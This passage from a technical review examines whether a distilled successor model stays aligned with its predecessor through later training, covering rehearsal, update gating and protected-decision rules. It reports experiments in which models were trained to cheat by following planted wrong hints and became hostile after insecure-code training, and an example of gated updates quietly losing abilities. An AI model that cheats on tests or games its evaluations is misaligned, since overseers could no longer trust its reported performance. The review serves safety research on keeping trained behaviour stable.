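The difference can be much larger when the models have little in common except a score. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

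The researchers traced this to habits in the models' reasoning. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen more often checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. When they first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, especially backtracking, it then improved as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Examples filled with empty reasoning left Llama at around 30–35%.

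This case mostly shows that crude tests can miss differences between models. The two models' answers already differed before the reinforcement learning, and comparing the text would have revealed the difference. A successor trained on Qwen's written answers would have had examples of the useful habits to copy.

Models that all score zero on a task can respond differently to the same further training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After identical reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B averaged 47.6% over three seeds.

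Qu then checked Gemma's training logs. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail about 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning had amplified a skill too rare for the test to detect reliably, as the arithmetic on rare behaviour predicts. These were toy problems, and the three models differed in architecture and pretraining.

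### How well do scores predict later results?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

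Pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct) and prediction loss on held-out examples both predicted the final ranking better than the ordinary score did. For Llama models fine-tuned on different amounts of the same data, the rank correlation with the final results was 0.75 for the ordinary score, 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.94 for held-out loss. Repeating the same examples too many times explains part of the difference. Before reinforcement learning, models trained with eight passes over the data scored higher than models trained with two, but afterwards they scored lower.

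Later training can also narrow the gap between models that start with different scores. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3 models on more examples raised their scores substantially, but the models all scored nearly the same after reinforcement learning. The study covers only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers also repeated each reinforcement-learning run at least four times and reported the best result, so their figures are closer to the best a model can achieve than to what a developer should expect from one run.

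Later papers mostly agree that a single score is not enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that a model's success over many attempts indicated whether reinforcement learning would help it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests checking the variety of a model's outputs beforehand as well, since over-trained checkpoints with low variety tend to do badly.

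*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model. The one from 16 passes of fine-tuning scored higher than the one from eight, but it collapsed during reinforcement learning while the other did not. Training software and answer-generating software always compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and this discrepancy was about five times larger in the checkpoint that collapsed.

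However, higher scores aren't always misleading. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), models fine-tuned for one, two and three passes scored 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% on programming olympiad problems after 30 steps of reinforcement learning. Three passes may have been too few to do harm.

None of these papers compares a successor with the model it copied, but they are still useful to someone planning a replacement. Pass@64, held-out loss and variety depend only on a model's output probabilities, so a successor that closely matches its predecessor's full probabilities will also nearly match it on these measures. This removes one known reason for the two to respond differently to further training. A close match does not remove the reason in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the probabilities already agreed.

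### How often does removed behaviour return?

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested whether harmless training brings back an unwanted behaviour that has been trained out of a model. They taught GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following wrong hints planted in the prompt, then compared several ways of removing the behaviour. One was their own method, PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model sometimes starts partway through a recorded bad answer and has to recover.

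Next they trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating. The table gives each model's cheating rate. Of the questions the model answered correctly without a hint, this is the share where the planted hint changed its answer to the wrong one.

| How the researchers removed the cheating | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% before, 11.5% after | 3.6% before, 4.2% after |
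| Reinforcement learning | 6.3% before, 12.7% after | 79.1% before, 4.9% after |
| PEARL | 1.7% before, 3.8% after | 1.4% before, 3.8% after |

(Reinforcement learning alone failed on Qwen, which stopped giving sensible answers and kept following hints until the reasoning examples repaired it.)

A little cheating returned, but even the highest rate afterwards was well below the 26.1% and 19.8% of the original models, which nobody had taught to cheat. The test used 200 questions, and GPT-OSS answered only about 110 of them correctly without a hint. The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% is therefore five or six questions, and PEARL's rise on the same model is about two. The first two methods left GPT-OSS with nearly equal cheating rates, which were still nearly equal after the harmless training.

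In a second experiment, how well the repairs lasted depended heavily on the later training. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS on insecure code, after which it gave harmful or hostile answers to 29.5% of ordinary open-ended questions. Reinforcement learning reduced this rate to 0.75% and PEARL reduced it to zero, and training on the reasoning examples barely changed either result. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 3.2% for the model repaired by reinforcement learning but stayed near zero for PEARL. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced the rate to 3.6%, but it rose to 17.4% after only 6,000 examples of insecure code. All these models kept their old weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test fresh successors.

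### How often would an ordinary successor diverge?

These experiments don't show how often matched models diverge when trained further, because the researchers generally chose models they expected to differ, and each group defined a match differently. The accidental differences between closely matched models were gradual, such as slower learning or refusal rates that fell by a few more points, unlike the collapse that Bakman and colleagues engineered. A developer therefore has more reason to expect gradual drift than sudden failure, but the evidence comes from only a handful of small models.

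To settle whether matching models still match after further training, researchers would stop a predecessor partway through reinforcement learning and distil it into many successors, each starting from different fresh weights. They would then give the predecessor and all the successors identical further training and compare their behaviour, not just their rewards. They would also need to continue the predecessor several times with different random seeds, because two runs from the same checkpoint can drift apart, and only a difference larger than that drift would count against the successors.

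There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Iterated relearning is close, but its successor models had already trained on reward before they replaced their predecessors, and the researchers compared scores. Lee and colleagues' experiment with a teacher and a fresh student is closer in some ways, but they tracked how quickly the models learned one missing skill, not how the rest of their behaviour changed.

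The number of runs needed would depend on the size of the difference the researchers hoped to detect. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two averages takes about 16(s/d)² runs in each group, where s is the standard deviation between runs. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, s was 0.8 points for the web copy's loss of refusals. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference would take about 10 runs per group, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 41.

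A rare successor could go badly wrong without changing the average much. If 20 successors all turned out well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that go wrong would be 14%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 successors without a failure. Each would need its own distillation and its own continuation of the training run, so for now the experiment is realistic only with small models.

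## What can justify a claim about later updates?

Comparing outputs cannot establish how a successor will respond to later training, and there are too few experiments on matched models to give reliable odds. A developer who needs a guarantee about later updates has to get it by building the successor in a particular way, limiting the updates, or testing for as long as training continues. Each approach needs an assumption that may not hold, and most support a weaker claim than that the two models will keep behaving alike.

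### Building the successor from the old weights

If the new network is a larger version of the old one, the developer can calculate the new network's weights so that both compute exactly the same function. Net2Net, a method that Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens published in 2015, widens a layer by copying some of its units and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies. It deepens a network by inserting a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. The outputs match on every context, so the developer doesn't need probe contexts.

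The enlarged network may still learn differently. Take the two-weight model f(x) = w₂w₁x with both weights equal to 1, and give it a second hidden unit that copies the first. The tangent kernel, which sets how far a small training step moves the output, depends on how the developer shares out the weights:

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
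| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight halved | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both weights divided by √2 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 2 |

Halving the outgoing weight makes the network learn 25% faster at first. Dividing both the incoming and outgoing weights by √2 instead keeps the original kernel, and under plain gradient descent the widened network then matches the original after every step, whatever the training data. This guarantee holds only because the two units always receive the same gradients and remain copies, so the extra unit adds nothing. Net2Net can add a little noise so that the copies become different and useful, but the match is then no longer exact. The guarantee also fails under Adam, whose first step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the original's output to 1.020 and the widened network's to 1.028.

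OpenAI used this kind of surgery during the ten months it trained OpenAI Five. After each operation, the developers kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that Adam's running averages could adjust to the new parameters before training changed those parameters. Afterwards, they trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final design and game environment. Rerun took two months and about a fifth as much computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery, because Rerun also benefited from settings that had taken the developers months to find. But it does show that preserving the outputs at each operation wasn't enough to bring OpenAI Five to the level its final architecture could reach.

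*Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) sets an explicit goal for how a language model trains after it is enlarged. Its growth operators increase the model's width or depth and also convert the rest of the training state, including the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule. A good operator must keep the loss the same immediately before and after the change, and the enlarged model's loss must then fall as fast, for the same computation, as that of a model of the new size trained from scratch. A developer can confirm from the operator's construction that the loss will match, but has to check the rate of learning by experiment.

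The paper's operators passed both tests, and the grown models followed the loss curves of models trained from scratch. This is good evidence that growth need not slow learning, but weaker evidence that a successor will behave as its predecessor would have, because the grown models were compared with different models of the new size. Two models can also have the same average loss even if one has become worse at refusing harmful requests and the other at arithmetic.

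### Matching sensitivities

No exact construction is available if the successor has fresh weights or an unrelated architecture. The developer could instead train it to match more than the predecessor's outputs. Some distillation methods also match the Jacobian, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This helps the student copy how the teacher's outputs change when an input changes slightly, but it doesn't control how training changes the student. The two-weight models (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function, so they have the same derivatives with respect to x, yet their tangent kernels are 2 and about 100.

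Training depends on the derivatives with respect to the parameters. Networks with different architectures have different parameters, so the developer can't match these derivatives one by one. The tangent kernel avoids this problem by summing over all of a network's parameters, which gives a number that the developer can compare between any two networks.

Suppose the models train on input x′ with squared error. Let e be the predecessor's error on x′, ε the gap between the two outputs there, and κ the gap between the two kernels for x and x′. After one step with learning rate η, the changes in the models' outputs on x differ, to first order, by at most

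η × (κ|e| + |K|ε)

where K is the successor's kernel for the two inputs. With η = 0.01, e = 1, κ = 0.1, K = 2 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.0014. Matching only the outputs would make ε small but leave κ, and therefore the limit, uncontrolled.

This covers only one small step, because the kernel can change during training. For example, the two-weight (1, 1) model and a one-weight model, f(x) = √2 × θ × x with θ starting at 1/√2, both output x for every x and have the kernel 2xx′. If both train on x = 1 with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two-weight model outputs 1.21 after one step and the one-weight model outputs 1.20. After five steps, the outputs are 1.81 and 1.67. The two-weight model's kernel grows as its weights grow, while the one-weight model's kernel stays the same.

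Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in a certain infinite-width limit. In that limit, matching it once would be enough. Ordinary networks learn partly by changing their internal representations, which changes the kernel, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison as training went on.

Matching the tangent kernel would also take a lot of computation. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the kernel between just two contexts is a table of 10 billion numbers. A developer could sample a few entries by choosing a token in each context and taking the dot product of the two gradients. This is practical as a test, but using it as a training loss requires differentiating through the gradients. Under Adam, two models with the same tangent kernel could still update differently because their optimizers store different statistics from past gradients.

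### Limiting each update

Another approach accepts that the models may learn differently and limits how far either can move. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps each new policy close to the one before it. The theorem behind it guarantees that the true improvement is at least

estimated improvement − [4Aγ / (1 − γ)²] × D

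A is the largest absolute advantage of any action, γ is the discount on future reward, and D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the factor in front of D is 39,600. Even a divergence of 0.0001 nats would subtract about 4 from the guaranteed improvement in total discounted reward, so the steps would have to be tiny. TRPO therefore limits the average divergence over sampled situations instead of the largest over all situations. This makes training practical, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

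Limiting how far each model drifts during training also limits how far apart the two can finish. Suppose the successor and predecessor start at a total variation distance of g, and training keeps each within d of its own starting point. By the triangle inequality, they finish at most g + 2d apart. With g = 0.02 and d = 0.05, the limit is 0.12. This holds for any architectures, optimizers and kernels.

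But the same limit restricts useful learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose by 62 percentage points during training, so its answers to those problems must have moved by a total variation of at least 0.62. If d is large enough to allow that, 2d exceeds 1, the maximum total variation, so a limit of 2d rules nothing out.

Limiting each step separately also offers little protection over a long run. A KL divergence of 0.0001 nats allows a total variation of up to about 0.007. If every step moved the model that far in the same direction, the sum would exceed 1, the maximum possible total variation, after 142 steps.

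A KL penalty against a fixed reference prevents this accumulation, but only if its weight is large enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference. A model that scores at least as well as the reference on this objective can have a divergence of at most 1/β. Applied to whole answers, the weight of 0.001 that Cui and colleagues used would allow 1,000 nats. DeepSeek replaced its reference about 26 times over the run, so its penalty did not limit the final model's divergence from the original one.

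Both methods measure drift on the contexts that the run samples, and those measurements may reveal nothing about drift elsewhere. In the family of two-context models, limiting the change in output on context a to 0.2 would still allow a change of any size on context b. The developer can add b or a broad sample of ordinary prompts to the penalty, but has to think to include them.

### Checking every update

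A developer who can't predict what an update will do can make the update, test the result, and undo it if necessary. HeirCommit, a rule that Yang and colleagues propose for language models that write their own training tasks, does this after each round of training. Its controller freezes the updated model and compares it with the previous model on questions that weren't used to produce the update. If the average gain exceeds a threshold τ, the controller keeps the updated model. Otherwise it restores the previous model, along with its optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and random-number generators.

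Their Theorem 1 limits the risk of keeping a bad update. If the questions are fresh and each answer is simply right or wrong, an update with no true benefit passes with a probability of at most

exp(−mτ² / 2)

where m is the number of questions. To keep this risk below δ, the developer sets τ to √(2 ln(1/δ) / m). The formula contains no correction for the number of candidate models that the developer tried first, because the fresh questions had no influence on which candidate won.

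With 32 questions, as in the paper's main experiments, and a 5% risk, τ is 0.43, so an update would pass only if its measured accuracy gain exceeded 43 percentage points. Accepting measured gains of just over 2 points requires about 15,000 questions.

When there are many rounds, the developer has to divide the total risk, δ, among them. Yang and colleagues suggest allowing round t a risk of δ / [t(t + 1)]. These amounts add up to no more than δ however long training lasts, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never keeps a harmful update. Later rounds are allowed less risk and so need more questions, though the number grows slowly. With δ = 5% and a threshold of 2 points, round 1 needs about 18,000 questions, round 10 needs 38,000 and round 10,000 needs 107,000. Each round needs a fresh set, so it makes sense to check after blocks of training steps instead of after every step.

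The rule also worked well in practice with much smaller tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to 64 real updates from each of three systems that generate their own training tasks. They counted an update as harmful if it made correct answers to a separate set of questions less likely.

| System | Harmful share if every update is kept | Updates HeirCommit kept | Harmful share of those | Share of useful updates kept |
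|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Self-Play | 57.8% | 25 of 64 | 16.0% | 77.8% |
| R-Zero | 76.6% | 15 of 64 | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Agent0 | 46.9% | 33 of 64 | 15.2% | 82.4% |

Keeping the same number of updates at random would have left the harmful share unchanged, so the fresh questions caused the improvement. The final percentages are based on only four, two and five harmful updates. Theorem 1 does not explain the result, because these runs used a threshold of zero, at which the formula gives a useless limit of 1. In a separate ten-round experiment, removing the confirmation step lowered the average mathematics score from 31.8% to 29.8%, a larger drop than from removing any other component tested.

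Even with a positive threshold, the theorem concerns average performance. An update that corrects 6% of answers and makes 4% wrong that were previously right counts as a gain of 2 points. A developer who wants the successor to stay close to its predecessor would have to measure how often the two disagree, or how often a right answer becomes wrong (a negative flip), and set a limit.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, account for gains and losses separately. They study agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and changing the harness fixes enough of those failures to add 0.05 to its overall score. If performance on the other 60% changes by at most 0.05 on average, losses on those tasks lower the overall score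 by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the net gain is at least 0.02. Their rule accepts a change only if this lower limit remains positive after allowing for measurement error.

These guaranteed gains provably add up over any number of accepted changes, even when later changes depend on earlier ones. If the mix of tasks shifts between steps, the developer has to subtract the total size of the shifts from the total guaranteed gain. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where the contexts keep changing as the model improves.

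Such caution can nearly stop progress. On a set of data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues tried three methods that each generated 96 changes. On extra test problems, between 26% and 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, but the rule approved only 2 of the 288 changes. One rejected change had an estimated benefit nearly three times the required minimum, and further tests supported it, but the original 48 validation tasks were too few to rule out a much smaller benefit.

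### Protecting a list of judgements

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) presents an acceptance rule for preserving particular decisions instead of an average score. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh's experiments use a small simulated world in which an agent earns reward for its own work but must also bring water within two steps to anyone who asks. If the water is poisoned, the agent must replace it first.

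Part of the agent's network, called the readout, turns the hidden activations into a decision to permit or forbid each action. Training on other tasks changes the hidden activations and can ruin those decisions. Balogh's rule therefore handles each proposed update as follows:

1. Apply the update to a copy of the hidden layers.
2. Search for new readout weights that give the right decision on every protected example, with a margin of at least m.
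3. If such weights exist and their overall size is no more than B, accept the update and the new readout together.
4. If not, try half the update, then a quarter, and so on. If no size works, keep the old network.

The limit on weight size matters because enormous weights can still separate two examples that have become nearly identical inside the network. Suppose the network represents a permitted action by the number d and a forbidden one by −d. The smallest readout weight that separates them with margin m is m/d. With m = 0.5 and a weight limit of B = 2, the rule accepts updates that keep d at 0.25 or above and blocks those that would make it smaller. Balogh's Theorem 7 gives the corresponding condition for any number of examples and dimensions, and proves that the rule preserves every protected decision through any sequence of proposed updates.

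In the experiment, the network also controlled an agent in a second simulated world, where one word was harmful to say. Balogh trained the hidden layers to represent harmful and harmless speech in the same way, while also training them on another task. The rule preserved all 48 protected decisions in each of three networks, and the error on the other task still fell by 78% to 87%. Without the rule, as many as 18 of the 48 decisions were wrong at some point during training. But in one run, the rule completely rejected 72 of 120 proposed updates.

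The 48 decisions covered everything that could happen in these worlds. Balogh sorts situations and actions into "roles" that ignore details such as a person's name. The proof requires the network to represent every case with the same role identically. The list must contain a correctly labelled example of each role, and training must not be able to alter the acceptance rule.

Balogh also shows what happens when the list is incomplete. If two people can ask for water at once, an agent with two steps left can't put off helping, because waiting would leave it time to serve only one of them. The old roles don't record the second request, so the old decisions allow the delay.

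No such list exists for a language model. A developer replacing one could still protect the predecessor's decisions on a set of critical prompts, such as whether to refuse each one. Later training could not then reverse those decisions, but the guarantee would cover only those prompts and any others that the network represents almost identically. Balogh leaves open whether large models form anything like the roles that would extend the guarantee to more prompts.

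### Rehearsing the next updates

Bakman and colleagues' impossibility proof applies to a tester who can only query the models. A developer who owns both models can also train copies of them and see what happens:

1. Save the full learner state of the predecessor and the successor.
2. Train a copy of each on the same batches, with the settings planned for the resumed run.
3. Compare the copies on held-out probe contexts, including some unrelated to the training.
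4. Repeat with different batches, and also train several copies of the predecessor with different random seeds to see how far identical models drift apart.
5. Discard the copies.

Pu and colleagues recommend a similar design, paired continuations with equal budgets, for testing whether a change to a system's self-improvement method helps. They treat total cost as a separate question because a better method may also cost more.

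A rehearsal supports a statistical claim about updates like the ones tested. Suppose the developer draws 300 batches at random from the data for the next stage, trains a fresh copy of each model on each batch, and finds that the gap always stays below some chosen limit. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of such batches would push the gap past that limit. The 600 training steps would be about 6% of a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, and comparing the models after each batch would take additional compute.

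That claim covers only the first update after the swap. Longer pilots provide evidence about more updates, and they can also expose differences that are too rare to find beforehand. In the earlier example of amplification, a test of 10,000 answers could easily miss the unwanted behaviour at the swap. After a 50-step pilot, the behaviour appears in about 0.12% of answers, so the same test should find about 12 examples.

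But a short pilot can miss a later failure, as it would have in Sheng and colleagues' replayed run, where accuracy rose before it collapsed. That collapse also depended on training on saved answers, so a developer who plans to resume reinforcement learning should run some pilots in which each model generates its own answers, even though the two copies then no longer train on the same data.

### Proofs about self-modification

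Researchers have long studied a more ambitious question, whether a system that rewrites itself can establish that every later version will be an improvement. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own code only after it finds a formal proof that the change raises its expected utility. This gives a guarantee about each change, provided the proof system is sound and the utility is the right one. Nobody can write such a proof for an ordinary update to a large neural network.

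Researchers studying Vingean reflection ask how a system could trust a successor whose individual decisions it can't predict. Part of the difficulty is that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. So a system that requires proof before trusting a successor has no straightforward way to approve one that relies on the same rules of proof.

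Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can judge every possible program perfectly, which would mean always reaching a verdict, accepting every true improvement and rejecting everything else. For any test that supposedly does this, they construct a program that runs the test on itself, then fails its task if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help, and keeping the test secret only makes such a program harder to find.

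This theorem has limited relevance to mid-run replacement, because an ordinary training step doesn't produce a program that runs the developer's tests on itself. The theorem only rules out a gate that works for every program, so a gate could still work well for a particular run. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. A gate that requires proofs, as the Gödel machine does, avoids false approvals but misses infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can always be correct if it judges a finite number of candidates by what they do within a fixed time limit.

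The time limit creates a different problem, because the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but none within the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update then makes it fast enough at one task and unable to solve another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. A gate that checks the measured score would have approved every update, although the program can no longer solve half its tasks.

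This example does not require a program designed to fool the gate. Reinforcement learning with a limit on answer length creates a similar incentive, because a correct answer that exceeds the limit may receive no reward. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the lost abilities.

Wang and colleagues identify another condition for trusting repeated tests, which is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models that a system could reach as it changes. They prove that learning from a limited sample remains reliable, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if such a limit exists. For example, a system that fits polynomials to data might raise their degree whenever this improves its score. Without a cap on the degree, it can eventually fit almost any finite dataset, and success on the data no longer indicates success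 elsewhere. A developer who repeatedly replaces a model with a larger one would need to cap its growth or keep enlarging the test.

Cai and colleagues also prove that measurements of the first update cannot guarantee anything about later updates if there is no restriction on what those updates can do. They describe two agents that each face four equally common tasks. Both can solve one task at the start, and the same first update teaches both a second. Every measurement up to this point is the same for both agents. The next update teaches one agent a third task, while the other never improves again.

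Their proof allows a modification to have any effect on an agent in a state the agent hasn't reached before. Gradient descent is more constrained, because the learner state and the data determine each update. But a developer generally can't predict the result of thousands of updates without running them, and in reinforcement learning the later data doesn't exist yet. In practice, a successful pilot is evidence about later training only to the extent that later training resembles the pilot.

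The following table sets out what each approach requires and what a developer could claim after using it.

| Approach | Main assumption | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact construction | The new architecture can reproduce the old network's function | The outputs are identical on every context at the swap; later learning is identical only in special cases |
| Matching tangent kernels | The next step is small, and the sampled pairs of contexts are representative | The next update will have a similar effect on both models |
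| Limiting drift | The limits hold on the contexts that matter | The gap will not exceed g + 2d on those contexts |
| Checking every update | Each test uses fresh questions that represent actual use, with a positive threshold | With a chosen level of confidence, every update kept improves the average score |
| Protecting judgements | The list is complete and correct, and training cannot alter the acceptance rule | The protected decisions survive all later updates |
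| Rehearsal | Later updates resemble the pilot updates | The models will probably respond alike to updates of the kind and number tested |
| Formal proof | The proof system is sound, and the utility captures what the developer wants | Every accepted change is an improvement, though the system will miss many others |
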